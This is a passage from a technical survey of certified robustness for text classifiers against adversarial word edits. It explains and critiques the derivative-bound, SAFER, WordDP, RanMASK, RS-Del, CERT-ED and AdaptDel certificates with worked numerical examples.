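The inequality in Proposition 1 is true, but with the same matrix it is never tighter than Bouri and Saoud's. Their term with $M$ already bounds the change, and adding the term with $T$ can only loosen that bound. Second derivatives would help if the first term used the actual derivative at the original text, which the developer can compute exactly. Suppose that derivative is 0.1, its bound over the whole range is 1, the second derivative is at most 0.5, and the input moves by 0.4. The matrix alone limits the change to 0.4, and Proposition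 1 limits it to 0.44. Using the actual derivative gives 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. This version needs a smooth network, because the derivative of a ReLU or max-pooling layer can change abruptly, and the second-derivative bound does not account for that.

Proposition 1 is not yet a certificate for a text. The developer first needs the largest change $d_j$ that any permitted synonym can make to each input number. The bounds must also reach the label scores. S-GBT's formulas stop earlier, at the output of a single LSTM step or at the features that a convolutional network passes to its final layer. For an LSTM they must cover every step, because an edit near the beginning changes the state that all later steps receive, and S-GBT computes its bound only for the last step in each reading direction. With $M$ and $T$ extended to the scores, the text is certified for label $y$ if, for every rival $c$,

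$$F_y(x)-F_c(x)>\sum_j(M_{yj}+M_{cj})\,d_j+\tfrac12\sum_{j,k}(T_{yjk}+T_{cjk})\,d_jd_k.$$

Both papers use their bounds mainly as a training penalty, summing the entries so that training shrinks them. The accuracies they call certified were measured under attack. With the penalty, Bouri and Saoud trained an LSTM on IMDB in 25 seconds per pass through the data, compared with nearly five minutes for interval training.

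The Growth Bound Matrix covers LSTMs, convolutional networks and S4, a network that updates its state with linear equations. S-GBT covers only LSTMs and convolutional networks, and it adds nothing where the second derivatives are zero, as in linear updates or ReLU networks with max pooling. Bouri and Saoud also placed a frozen BERT in front of an LSTM or a convolutional network. Their matrix bounds only the layers after BERT, and changing one word can change BERT's vectors for all the other words, so a certificate would need a separate bound on BERT.

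### What an ensemble receives

| Method | Networks | Permitted edits | Result for one text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds, Jia and colleagues | Word averages, convolutional, LSTM, attention | Listed synonyms at every position | Certified or undecided |
| Interval bounds, Huang and colleagues | Shallow convolutional | A limited number of synonym or character swaps | Certified or undecided |
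| Linear bounds, La Malfa and colleagues | Convolutional, LSTM | Replacement of chosen words | Distance in word-vector space |
| ARC | LSTM | User-defined edits, including some deletions | Certified or undecided |
| Lipschitz constant, Abad Rocamora and colleagues | Convolutional | Character insertion, deletion and substitution | Number of edits |
| Derivative bounds, Bouri and Saoud and *S-GBT* | LSTM, convolutional; S4 for first derivatives only | Listed synonyms | Range for internal outputs, not yet a certificate |

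In an ensemble of separately trained models, each of these certificates covers one member. Interval bounds and ARC either certify the member's prediction on a text or leave it undecided. A Lipschitz constant gives a radius, which certifies the prediction against any smaller number of edits. Certificates can be counted together only if they refer to the same edit set, so a member certified against synonyms and a member certified against two character edits do not count as two certified votes against either adversary.

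## Certifying against word substitutions by voting over altered copies

Voting over altered copies requires only the labels that the base classifier assigns, whereas bounding a network's outputs requires its weights and a separate rule for each type of layer. The same voting proof therefore works for a small convolutional network, BERT, or a model whose internals the developer cannot see. The remaining step is to find $q$, the most that a permitted edit can change any vote share.

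### Replacing words at random

SAFER, the method of Ye and colleagues, uses two sets for each word $w$. The synonym set $S(w)$ holds the words the adversary may substitute for $w$, and the neighbour set $P(w)$ holds the replacements the developer may use. To make a copy of a text, the developer replaces every word with one drawn uniformly at random from its neighbour set.

Suppose the adversary changes "found" to "discovered". Copies of the original text take a word from the neighbour set of "found" at that position, and copies of the edited text take one from the neighbour set of "discovered". If each set has 100 words and they share 90, each shared word has a 1% chance of appearing in either case. The two texts produce different copies only when the draw lands on one of the ten words that the sets don't share. The overlap here is 0.9. For the word $w_i$ at position $i$, the proof uses the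 smallest overlap that any permitted synonym gives:

$$o_i=\min_{w'\in S(w_i)}\frac{|P(w_i)\cap P(w')|}{|P(w_i)|}.$$

The draws at different positions are independent, so the overlaps multiply. If the adversary changes two words, a copy is equally likely to come from either text whenever both draws land on shared words. Votes on such copies add the same amount to the vote shares of both texts. In the worst case, every other copy of the original votes for the winner and every other copy of the edited text votes against it. An adversary who may change up to $R$ words does most damage with the $R$ smallest overlaps, written here as $o_{(1)}\le o_{(2)}\le\dots\le o_{(R)}$. No label's vote share can therefore move by more than

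$$q=1-\prod_{j=1}^{R}o_{(j)}.$$

If an adversary can change only two words in a text, and their overlaps are 0.9 and 0.8, the product is 0.72 and $q$ is 0.28. With vote shares of 0.95 and 0.05, the worst case is 0.67 against 0.33, so the label holds. A third changeable word with an overlap of 0.8 would raise $q$ to 0.424 and leave 0.526 against 0.474. If the third overlap were 0.7, $q$ would be 0.496 and the proof would fail.

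The argument assumes that a word and its synonyms have neighbour sets of the same size. If the sizes differed, a shared word would be more likely in copies of one text than in copies of the other. The argument also assumes that synonymy is symmetric, which Ye and colleagues ensure by counting two words as synonyms when the cosine similarity of their vectors is at least 0.8.

In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the adversary could replace every word at once. The certificate still works on long reviews because most words have an overlap of exactly 1 and add nothing to $q$. Fourteen words with an overlap of 0.95 would be enough to push $q$ above one half. They group words connected by chains of synonyms. If a group has at most $K$ words, the whole group becomes the neighbour set of each member, so swapping one member for another leaves the distribution of copies unchanged. Only words in larger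 groups can increase $q$, because their neighbour sets hold just the $K$ closest words and differ from one member to the next.

Raising $K$ brings the overlaps closer to 1, but it also puts less suitable words into the copies. With a convolutional network on IMDB, Ye and colleagues measured both effects:

| Neighbour set size $K$ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
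| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

At $K=1{,}000$ the method certifies nearly every review that it labels correctly, but it labels a third of them wrongly.

Ye and colleagues compared SAFER with interval training in 2020. On 1,250 IMDB reviews, the same kind of convolutional network reached a certified accuracy of 81.16% with SAFER and 79.74% with Jia and colleagues' interval training. The difference is about 18 reviews, which may be chance. On 6,500 Amazon reviews with five possible labels, SAFER reached 24.92% against 14.00% for interval training, a clear improvement but still a low figure. The larger gain came from the choice of network. With SAFER, a character-level convolutional network reached 82.03% on IMDB and BERT reached the 87.35% reported earlier, while the interval methods could handle neither network.

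### A bound from differential privacy

*Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2021; a different Wang from the lead author of *CluCERT*) uses differential privacy to obtain a similar guarantee. A randomized computation on a database is differentially private if changing one record multiplies the probability of any output by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, where a small $\varepsilon$ means strong privacy. The paper's method, WordDP, treats a text as the database and its words as the records.

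If every permitted edit changes each label's expected score by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, an edit could at worst lower the winning label's score by that factor and raise a rival's by the same factor. The prediction therefore cannot change if the winning score is more than $e^{2\varepsilon}$ times every rival's. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the winning score must be more than about 2.7 times the rival's, or 0.73 against 0.27 with two labels. With $\varepsilon=1.5$, it must be more than about 20 times the rival's, or 0.95 against 0.05, and WordDP certified almost no IMDB reviews at that setting.

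WordDP makes copies by replacing up to $L$ words with synonyms and gives more weight to copies that barely change the base classifier's scores. It took 6.25 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 230 seconds for SAFER. Wang and colleagues attribute SAFER's slowness to computing overlaps between word sets, but a developer could compute them once for the whole vocabulary.

The proof has a gap because a factor can limit the change only if the original and the edited text can produce the same copies. The edited text can produce copies that the original cannot, differing from the original in up to $2L$ words, and no factor covers them. The problem disappears only if $L$ is large enough to cover every word that has synonyms. SAFER avoids it because $q$ already includes the copies that only one of the texts can produce.

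The experiments also leave some doubt about whether the certificate is sound. At its best setting on AG News, WordDP correctly labelled 71.9% of the attacked versions of texts it had certified. A sound certificate with accurate labels would give a figure near 100% if the attack used only the certified synonyms. But the attack took its synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, so some attacked texts may have been outside the edit set.

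### Hiding words at random

Both methods protect only against synonyms that the developer has listed. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, removed that condition by hiding words instead of replacing them. Their method, RanMASK, keeps $k$ of a text's $n$ words in each copy, chosen uniformly at random, and hides the rest behind a placeholder. BERT learned in training to guess words behind the same placeholder, so a model of this kind copes fairly well with gaps. Zeng and colleagues adapted the idea from Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi's 2020 method for images.

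A changed word affects only the copies that show it. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose the visible words, and $\binom{n-d}{k}$ of them avoid all $d$ changed words. The share of copies that show at least one changed word is

$$\Delta_d=1-\frac{\binom{n-d}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

and no vote share can move by more than this. The count depends only on where the changes are, so the adversary may put any word there.

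With two labels, the shares add up to 1, so the winner holds as long as its share minus $\Delta_d$ stays above one half. For a text of 50 words with five visible in each copy, the figures are:

| Changed words | Copies that show at least one | Winner's share must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 19.2% | 69.2% |
| 3 | 27.6% | 77.6% |
| 4 | 35.3% | 85.3% |
| 5 | 42.3% | 92.3% |
| 6 | 48.7% | 98.7% |
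| 7 | 54.6% | no share is enough |

The masking rate, the share of hidden words, limits the radius however the classifier votes. One changed word appears in $k/n$ of the copies, so if half or more of the words are visible, the method cannot certify even one change. Leaving a single word visible would allow a radius of up to 24 in the 50-word text, but the base classifier would have to label the text from that word alone.

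*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a variant that hides each token independently with a fixed probability $\rho$. All $d$ changed tokens are then hidden in $\rho^d$ of the copies, so the shift is at most $1-\rho^d$. At a masking rate of 90%, this bound is 47% for six changes and 52% for seven, so the radius can never exceed six, however long the text. A radius of 10 needs a rate above 93.3%, and a radius of 20 needs one above 96.6%. Such rates work better on longer texts because more words remain visible.

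The count also assumes that the positions are chosen without regard to the words. Zeng and colleagues tried a version that is more likely to hide words to which a language model assigns low probability, reasoning that an attacker probably put them there. They used it only in tests against attack programs. The certificate does not cover this version, since changing one word can alter the chance that other words are hidden.

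### The factor β

Zeng and colleagues' theorem has a smaller bound than $\Delta_d$. In the worst case above, every copy that shows a changed word had voted for the winner before the edit. Usually some of them had not, and the winner cannot lose votes it never had. Let $p_c(x)$ be the share of copies of $x$ that vote for label $c$, and let $\beta$ be the share voting for $c$ among those copies of the original that show at least one of the positions the adversary will change. Then

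$$p_c(x)-p_c(x')\le\beta\,\Delta_d.$$

The proof splits each vote share by whether the copies hide every changed position. Copies that do contribute equally to both shares, so they cancel in the difference. The remaining copies contribute at most $\beta\Delta_d$ to the original share and at least zero to the edited share, so the original share exceeds the edited share by at most $\beta\Delta_d$. The preprint by Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), also titled *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* gives the full proof.

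$\beta$ is hard to estimate because it depends on the positions the adversary chooses. A sound certificate requires the largest $\beta$ over all sets of $d$ positions. Zeng and colleagues instead drew 200 sets of positions at random, estimated $\beta$ for each from up to 10,000 masked copies, and averaged the results. The average was very close to the winner's ordinary vote share $p_c(x)$, so they used that share as $\beta$ in all their experiments.

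The agreement was inevitable. Every masked copy shows exactly $k$ words, so a randomly chosen set of $d$ positions is equally likely to include a visible word whichever copy we consider. Averaged over all such sets, $\beta$ therefore equals $p_c(x)$ exactly, for any classifier and any text. The experiment could not show whether some particular positions have a much higher $\beta$, and an adversary would look for those.

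The certificate can fail, for example on the 50-word text with five visible words and two labels. Suppose the base classifier votes positive on every copy that shows the word "love", so the true $\beta$ for that position is 1. These are 10% of the copies, and it votes positive on enough of the others to bring the positive share to 0.58. With $\beta=0.58$, the method calculates that one change lowers the share by at most 0.058, to 0.522, and certifies a radius of 1. But if the adversary replaces "love" with a word that turns all of those copies negative, the positive share falls to 0.48 and the label changes.

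Such texts are plausible. Zeng and colleagues discuss a text made of neutral words and a single "love" when they explain why heavy masking harms sentiment classification. A better argument from the same information cannot repair the shortcut either. If the developer knows only the vote share, $\Delta_d$ is the smallest sound bound whenever the winner's share is at least $\Delta_d$, because every copy that shows a changed word might have voted for the winner.

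A developer could keep part of the gain by also measuring how much the winner's votes depend on each word. For each position $i$, let $v_i$ be the share of all copies that both show word $i$ and vote for the winner. Changing $d$ words can lower the winner's vote share by at most the sum of the $d$ largest values of $v_i$. If the votes in the example were spread evenly over the words, every $v_i$ would be 0.058, which would justify a radius of 1. With "love" in the text, the largest $v_i$ is 0.1 and the proof correctly fails. The developer can estimate all the $v_i$ from the same masked copies, but must allow for error in each estimate.

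Later methods have kept the factor. *MaskPure* (2024), which refills the hidden words before classifying, also sets $\beta$ equal to the vote share, so the same objection applies. *RobustMask* (2025) adapts the counting bound to search engines, where it limits how far edits can raise a document's relevance score, and multiplies the bound by the average score of masked copies. This is valid only if the average is taken over the copies that show the edited words, for the worst edit the adversary could make.

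### From sampled votes to a radius

Even the 50-word text has 2,118,760 different masked copies, so the developer works from a sample, in which the winning label may by chance get a larger share of the votes than it would across all copies. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* warns that a certificate computed from raw sample shares may overstate the radius.

The usual remedy is a Clopper–Pearson bound. Suppose $K$ of $N$ sampled copies vote for a label. The lower bound $\underline{p}$ is the true share at which a result of $K$ or more votes would have a probability of exactly $\alpha$:

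$$\sum_{i=K}^{N}\binom{N}{i}\,\underline{p}^{\,i}(1-\underline{p})^{N-i}=\alpha.$$

The lower bound is the $\alpha$ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $K$ and $N-K+1$, or zero if $K$ is zero. Over repeated samples, the bound exceeds the true share at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the time.

Suppose 95 of 100 copies of the 50-word text agree, and the developer accepts a 5% chance of error. The lower bound is about 0.898, which is 0.398 above one half. The radius is therefore 4, because changing four words can move the share by up to 0.353, while changing five can move it by up to 0.423. If 3,800 of 4,000 copies agree, the share is still 95%, but the lower bound rises to about 0.944 and the radius to 5. Further sampling at the same share would not increase the radius, because a radius of 6 needs a lower bound above 0.987. Even a unanimous vote needs at least 237 copies to reach that.

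SAFER uses a cruder bound, Hoeffding's inequality, with an error probability $\delta$. For $C$ labels and $N$ copies, it requires the observed margin to exceed $2q$ by more than

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)+\ln C}{2N}}.$$

With 5,000 copies, two labels and $\delta=0.01$, the figures Ye and colleagues used for IMDB, this comes to 0.046. In the SAFER example above, the margin of 0.90 exceeds $2q=0.56$ by 0.34, well over 0.046, so the certificate holds. Hoeffding's inequality does not account for shares near 1 varying less from sample to sample. For 95% agreement among 5,000 copies and a 1% error probability, it gives a lower bound of 0.929 for one label, while Clopper–Pearson gives 0.942.

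The developer also has to decide which label to certify. Choosing it with the same votes used to compute the bound biases the result, because the leading label may be ahead by chance. If two labels each have a true share of exactly one half, either could get enough votes by chance to be falsely certified, and the chance of error can reach $2\alpha$. The standard procedure, which *Double Down on Defense* (2026) follows for image-matching software, draws one sample to choose the label and a separate one to compute its bound. Zeng and colleagues use 1,000 copies to choose and 5,000 to certify. If the chosen label is wrong, its bound from the second sample will almost always fall below one half, and the developer makes no claim.

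With more than two labels, a developer can use the same test, which requires the winner's lower bound minus the shift to stay above one half. This needs only one bound, but it ignores how the other labels split the remaining share. Suppose four labels have true shares of 0.60, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08 on the 50-word text. One change can bring the winner down to 0.50, so the test certifies nothing. Comparing the winner with the runner-up would give a radius of 2, because the 0.40 margin between them is more than twice the shift for two changes.

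The comparison needs a lower bound on the winner and an upper bound on the rival, and either bound can be wrong. With one rival, the developer gives each bound an error probability of $\alpha/2$, which keeps the total within $\alpha$. With four labels, any of the three rivals could overtake the winner, so a simple correction gives each of the four bounds an error probability of $\alpha/4$. In the example, 5,000 copies at a total error of 5% would then support a radius of 1 instead of 2. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022), whose certificates can need three bounds, sets their error probabilities at $\alpha$, $\alpha/2$ and $\alpha/3$. These add up to about $1.8\alpha$, so a developer who wants a total of $\alpha$ is safer using $\alpha/3$ for each.

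**Abstaining.** The certificate applies to the exact vote shares of an edited text, but the deployed classifier can only estimate them from a fresh sample of altered copies. An edit inside the certified radius might bring the winner's share down to 0.52. The wrong label would then win a vote of 100 copies about 31% of the time, and a vote of 5,000 copies about 0.2% of the time. To limit these errors, the classifier can apply the same statistical test when it predicts and return no label if the winner's lower bound is not above one half. Within the certified radius, an adversary can then cause an abstention, but causes a wrong label with probability at most $\alpha$. RanMASK's prediction step returns the label with the most votes without this test. *CERT-ED* handles a related case by reporting a radius of zero when the predicted label differs from the certified one.

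The error probability $\alpha$ applies to each text separately. At 5%, up to 50 of 1,000 bounds can be expected to fail, though a failed bound does not always lead to a wrong radius. To be 95% confident that all 1,000 bounds hold, the developer could set $\alpha$ to 0.00005 per text. In the example with 4,000 copies, the lower bound would drop only to about 0.93 and the radius would still be 5. Most of the computation goes into running the model. RanMASK's settings require 6,000 runs per text, or six million for a test set of 1,000.

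### What RanMASK certified

Zeng and colleagues tested RanMASK on AG News and on SST-2, which contains sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. They used RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT, as the base classifier and trained it on texts with words hidden at random. For each dataset they certified 1,000 randomly chosen test texts with an error probability of 5%. They reported the median radius and counted a misclassified text as a failure, so a median of 5 means at least half of the texts were correctly classified and certified against five changes.

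| Words hidden | AG News clean accuracy | AG News reported median radius | SST-2 clean accuracy | SST-2 reported median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | – | – | 92.4% | 1 |
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 84.3% | 1 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | none |
| 95% | 85.8% | 5 | – | – |

Their main result is a certified radius of five words for more than half of the AG News texts and two words for more than half of the SST-2 texts. The 2021 preprint reported the same figures.

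These figures are probably one word too high. RanMASK's certification procedure, as printed, tests zero changed words, then one, then two, and returns the first number that fails instead of the one before it. The results at low masking rates fit this reading. With 20% of the words hidden, one changed word appears in about 80% of the copies, so even a unanimous vote can't certify a single change, yet the reported median is 1. *MaskPure* similarly reports a median radius of 1 on AG News when it hides only 10% of the words. With this correction, the medians would be four words on AG News and one on SST-2.

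The shortcut for $\beta$ raises the figures further, though the published results do not show by how much. An average AG News text has 43 words, of which about four remain visible at a masking rate of 90%. Certifying four changes to such a text requires a vote share above 0.83 with the sound bound, but only 0.75 with the shortcut. The shortcut therefore certifies texts with vote shares between these thresholds without a valid proof.

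The trade-off between accuracy and radius does not depend on either problem. On AG News, raising the masking rate from 40% to 90% lowered clean accuracy by about five points and added four words to the median radius. A few words are often enough to identify a news topic, but a single word can determine the sentiment of an SST-2 sentence, and a 90% rate hides that word in most copies. Zeng and colleagues could not train a working classifier on SST-2 at that rate, where accuracy was 49.6%, no better than guessing. They ran their attack tests on SST-2 at a 30% rate, where the classifier was accurate but a sound certificate could not cover even one changed word.

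SAFER and RanMASK certify against different sets of edits, so SAFER's 87.35% on IMDB cannot be ranked against RanMASK's median radius on AG News. Neither certificate covers inserted words. Huang and colleagues later covered insertions by deleting words instead of masking them.

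## Extending the vote to insertions and deletions

A masked copy has as many positions as the text it came from. If the adversary inserts a word, the edited text has one more position than the original, so the two texts have no masked copies in common and the counting argument fails. Deleting words instead of masking them solves this problem. Each copy then contains only the surviving words, with no sign of the text's length or where the gaps were, so the two texts can have copies in common.

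Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, proved that random deletion alone certifies against any mix of insertions, deletions and substitutions. They call it a misconception that the random alterations must match the adversary's edits, since the proof only needs two nearby texts to produce similar collections of copies. They applied the method to malware detection, and the same group applied it to text a year later in *CERT-ED*.

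### The copies two texts share

The developer deletes each word independently with probability $\psi$, the deletion rate. Suppose the adversary changes "this film is good" to "this new film was good", with one insertion and one substitution. The words "this", "film" and "good" form the longest common subsequence of the two texts, which is the longest list of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed.

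The original has one word outside the shared list ("is"), and the edited text has two ("new" and "was"). At a deletion rate of 0.9, 90% of the original's copies lack "is", and 81% of the edited text's copies lack both "new" and "was". In both groups, each shared word has the same 10% chance of being kept, so the groups contain the same copies in the same proportions. The proof uses the votes on these copies and assumes the worst case for the rest.

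Let the original have $n$ words, the edited text $n'$ words and the shared list $m$ words. A copy that keeps only a particular selection of $j$ shared words comes from the original with probability $\psi^{n-j}(1-\psi)^j$ and from the edited text with probability $\psi^{n'-j}(1-\psi)^j$. The second probability is $\psi^{n'-n}$ times the first for every such selection.

Now let $\mu$ be the winner's vote share on the original. Copies that show a word outside the shared list make up $1-\psi^{n-m}$ of the total. Even if all of them voted for the winner, the copies built only from shared words must supply at least $\mu-1+\psi^{n-m}$ of its share. On the edited text, these copies supply $\psi^{n'-n}$ times as much, and the remaining copies cannot supply less than zero. The winner's new share $\mu'$ therefore satisfies

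$$\mu'\ge\psi^{\,n'-n}\left(\mu-1+\psi^{\,n-m}\right).$$

If the adversary makes $i$ insertions, $d$ deletions and $s$ substitutions, the length changes by $i-d$, and $d+s$ of the original's words disappear. Substituting these counts gives

$$\mu'\ge\psi^{\,i-d}\left(\mu-1+\psi^{\,d+s}\right).$$

In the film example, a vote share of 0.95 leaves a share of at least 0.9 × (0.95 − 0.1) = 0.765. The words that survive a shortest series of edits do not always form the longest common subsequence. For example, one shortest series of edits from "good film" to "film good" is two substitutions, which keep neither word, although the texts have a common subsequence of one word. The formula still holds because the argument works for any common subsequence, and a longer one only improves the bound.

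The bound can be loose when a text repeats a word. If the adversary deletes one "very" from "very very good", the proof matches the remaining "very" with one of the two in the original and assumes the worst about every copy that contains the other, even though some of those copies are identical to copies of the edited text. A tighter proof would have to calculate how likely each copy is to come from each text, which Huang and colleagues found intractable for edit distance. If all the words are different and the adversary only substitutes, the bound is as tight as the one for masking.

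### Why substitution sets the radius

With two labels, the winner keeps its lead as long as its guaranteed share stays above one half. For a vote share of 0.95 and a deletion rate of 0.9, the formula gives these guaranteed shares when the adversary makes only one type of edit:

| Edits | Substitutions only | Insertions only | Deletions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.540 | 0.561 | 0.915 |
| 6 | 0.481 | 0.505 | 0.906 |
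| 7 | 0.428 | 0.454 | 0.895 |
| 21 | 0.059 | 0.104 | 0.543 |
| 22 | 0.048 | 0.094 | 0.492 |

The prediction therefore survives five substitutions, six insertions or 21 deletions.

Deletions do little harm because every copy of the shortened text is also a possible copy of the original. Removing a word makes each such copy at most $1/\psi$ times as likely, so 21 deletions can multiply the losing label's 5% by about nine. Insertions do more harm because the copies that contain a new word might all vote for the other label, and each insertion can reduce the winner's share by a tenth of its current value. A single substitution does both kinds of damage, since it removes the copies that contained the old word and adds copies that contain the new one.

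An adversary who may mix the operations gains nothing from doing so. The bound can be written as

$$\psi^{\,i+s}-(1-\mu)\,\psi^{\,i-d}.$$

Replacing one insertion with a substitution leaves the first term alone and makes the subtracted term larger. Replacing one deletion with a substitution multiplies the whole expression by $\psi$. Both changes lower a positive bound, so the worst combination of $r$ edits consists of $r$ substitutions, and the mixed radius is the largest $r$ for which

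$$\mu-1+\psi^r>\tfrac12.$$

In the example it is 5. The largest possible shift in a vote share is $q=1-\psi^r$, the same as when the developer hides each word independently at the same rate. Covering insertions and deletions as well therefore doesn't weaken the bound. It may make the base classifier less accurate, because its input no longer shows where words are missing.

RS-Del compares the winner with one half even when there are several labels. Huang and colleagues added an upper bound on the runner-up's share for CERT-ED:

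$$p'\le\psi^{\,i-d}\,p+1-\psi^{\,i+s}.$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are the runner-up's shares on the original and the edited text. The last two terms are the share of the edited text's copies that show a new word, all of which might vote for the runner-up. Substitutions are again the worst case, and the label does not change if the margin exceeds $2(1-\psi^r)$.

### Which text the edits start from

CERT-ED's table of radii has the formulas for insertion and deletion the other way round. With the numbers above, they give a radius of 6 for an adversary who only deletes and 21 for one who only inserts. RS-Del's table also has the formulas this way round.

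Both papers count the edits that turn an unseen text into the text that the developer certifies. A filter that certifies an email after a spammer has added words needs the deletion radius, which is 21. A developer who certifies the clean email against added words gets a radius of 6. The mixed radius is the same in both cases.

### What a fixed deletion rate certified

As with masking, the deletion rate caps the radius regardless of text length. A large radius therefore requires a classifier that still works when nearly all of the text has been deleted.

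Malware detection suits the method well, because an executable file contains many thousands of bytes. Huang and colleagues trained MalConv, a convolutional network that reads a program's raw bytes, on files with most of their bytes deleted. On a dataset of Windows programs called Sleipnir2, the network voted on copies that kept only one byte in 200. Its clean accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% for the undefended network. Its median certified radius was 137 bytes, only about 0.06% of a file's length. The largest radius possible at that deletion rate is 138 bytes, so the rate limited the radius for the typical file. The voted classifier had a certified accuracy of 91% at 128 bytes.

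They also moved the decision threshold to favour the malicious label, since attackers want malware to pass as harmless and have little reason to make harmless files look malicious. This raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without lowering accuracy, but it reduced the radii for harmless files. A spam filter could use the same adjustment.

Text offers far fewer units to delete. For CERT-ED in 2024, Huang and colleagues trained RoBERTa on texts with words deleted at random. They drew 1,000 copies to choose each label and another 4,000 to bound its vote share, with a 5% chance of error. These are results for three of their five datasets, with misclassified texts counted as having a radius of zero:

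| Words deleted | Highest possible radius | AG News: clean accuracy, median radius | IMDB: clean accuracy, median radius | SpamAssassin: clean accuracy, median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 95.1%, 1 | 93.2%, 1 | 98.5%, 1 |
| 80% | 3 | 93.3%, 2 | 89.6%, 1 | 97.8%, 3 |
| 90% | 6 | 91.7%, 3 | 88.3%, 2 | 97.8%, 6 |
| 95% | 13 | 87.8%, 3 | 85.6%, 3 | 97.8%, 10 |
| 99% | 68 | 25.1%, 0 | 68.0%, 6 | 84.2%, 25 |

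SpamAssassin contains real emails labelled as spam or legitimate, averaging 228 words. At a deletion rate of 95%, the classifier sees about 11 words per email and is as accurate as it is at 80%. IMDB reviews are almost exactly as long, but their median radius at 95% is 3 instead of 10, because the copies often lose the few words that show whether a review is positive or negative. AG News texts average 38 words, so a rate of 99% deletes every word in about two thirds of the copies of a typical text, and the classifier can then only guess among the four topics.

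Huang and colleagues also tested RanMASK on the same datasets. At a 90% masking or deletion rate, the two methods had the same median radius on IMDB and SpamAssassin, and deletion had slightly higher clean accuracy. Masking did better on AG News, with a median radius of 4 against 3 and an accuracy of 92.4% against 91.7%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to masking preserving a text's length and the positions of its surviving words, which helps most when few words are left. In longer texts, though, the many placeholders may confuse the model.

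Huang and colleagues' RanMASK results also support the suspicion that the method's original figures are one word too high. On AG News, at masking rates of 80%, 90% and 95%, they measured medians of 2, 4 and 4, each exactly one lower than Zeng and colleagues had reported. This evidence is not conclusive, because the test sets and sample sizes were not identical.

Shorter copies also make deletion cheaper. Certifying an IMDB review took 3.3 seconds on one graphics processor with CERT-ED and 13.3 seconds with RanMASK.

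### A deletion rate that grows with the text

No single deletion rate suits texts of every length. At 90%, a 40-word news item keeps about four words, while a 920-word review keeps about 92, far more than a classifier usually needs to judge it. Longer texts could therefore use a higher rate, which would raise their ceiling.

*AdaptDel*, which the same group published in November 2025, sets the rate by the number of words $n$:

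$$\psi(n)=\max\left(\psi_{\min},\,1-\frac{k}{n}\right).$$

In the main experiments, $\psi_{\min}$ is 0.9 and $k$ is a tenth of the dataset's average length, rounded down. For IMDB, $k$ is 23, so a copy of any longer-than-average review keeps about 23 words. The deletion rate is 95% for a 460-word review and 97.5% for a 920-word review. Substitutions don't change the length, and the maximum number that can be certified rises to 13 for the shorter review and 27 for the longer one. Short texts need the minimum rate because without it a 46-word review would have a rate of 50%, at which even a unanimous vote cannot certify one substitution.

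The old proof fails under this rule because an insertion or deletion changes the length and therefore the rate. Take a two-word text, "good film", with $k=1$ and no minimum rate. The rate is 50%, and the four possible copies (the empty text, "good", "film" and "good film") each have a probability of 25%. The adversary inserts two words, and the rate rises to 75%. Both inserted words disappear from 56.25% of the new copies, which are distributed as follows:

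| Copy | Share of the original's copies | Share of the edited text's copies |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 25% | 31.6% |
| "good" | 25% | 10.5% |
| "film" | 25% | 10.5% |
| "good film" | 25% | 3.5% |

Under a fixed rate, all four shares would have changed by the same factor, but here the empty copy becomes more common and "good film" becomes rare. Suppose the winner has 75% of the original vote, having lost only one of the four copies. If it lost "good film", it keeps at least 52.7% after the edit. If it lost the empty copy, the guarantee drops to 24.6%. The fixed-rate formula with the new rate would give 0.75² × 0.75 = 42.2%, which is too high in the second case. The guarantee now depends on whether the winner's votes came from long or short copies, as well as on its vote share.

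### The knapsack bound

The fix is to find the worst possible distribution of votes over the copies. *AdaptDel* treats this as a knapsack problem, a standard problem of choosing items by weight and value. Each copy made only of shared words is an item. Its weight is its probability under the original text, and its value is its probability under the edited text. As before, the winner's votes on these copies must weigh at least $\mu-1+\psi^{n-m}$. The selection that reaches this weight with the least total value gives the smallest share the winner could be left with.

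All copies with $j$ words have the same ratio of value to weight, namely

$$\frac{\psi'^{\,n'}}{\psi^{\,n}}\left[\frac{\psi(1-\psi')}{\psi'(1-\psi)}\right]^{j},$$

where $\psi$ is the rate for the original and $\psi'$ the rate for the edited text. If the edit raises the rate, the bracket is below 1 and the longest copies lose the most value. The proof therefore gives the winner the longest copies first and adds shorter ones until it reaches the required weight. If the edit lowers the rate, it starts with the shortest copies. In the two-word example, the winner gets "good film", "good" and "film", which produces the 24.6%. When the last group of copies would overshoot the required weight, the proof rounds down. This makes the bound slightly lower than necessary, so it remains sound. If the two rates are equal, the bracket is 1 and the result matches the fixed-rate bound apart from this rounding,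 which *AdaptDel* puts at less than 10⁻⁷ in typical cases.

For long texts the correction is small. If an adversary inserts five words into a 460-word review, with a rate of 95% and a vote share of 0.95, the fixed-rate formula guarantees a share of 0.735 and the knapsack bound about 0.733. Even an error this small could give a text near the threshold a false certificate.

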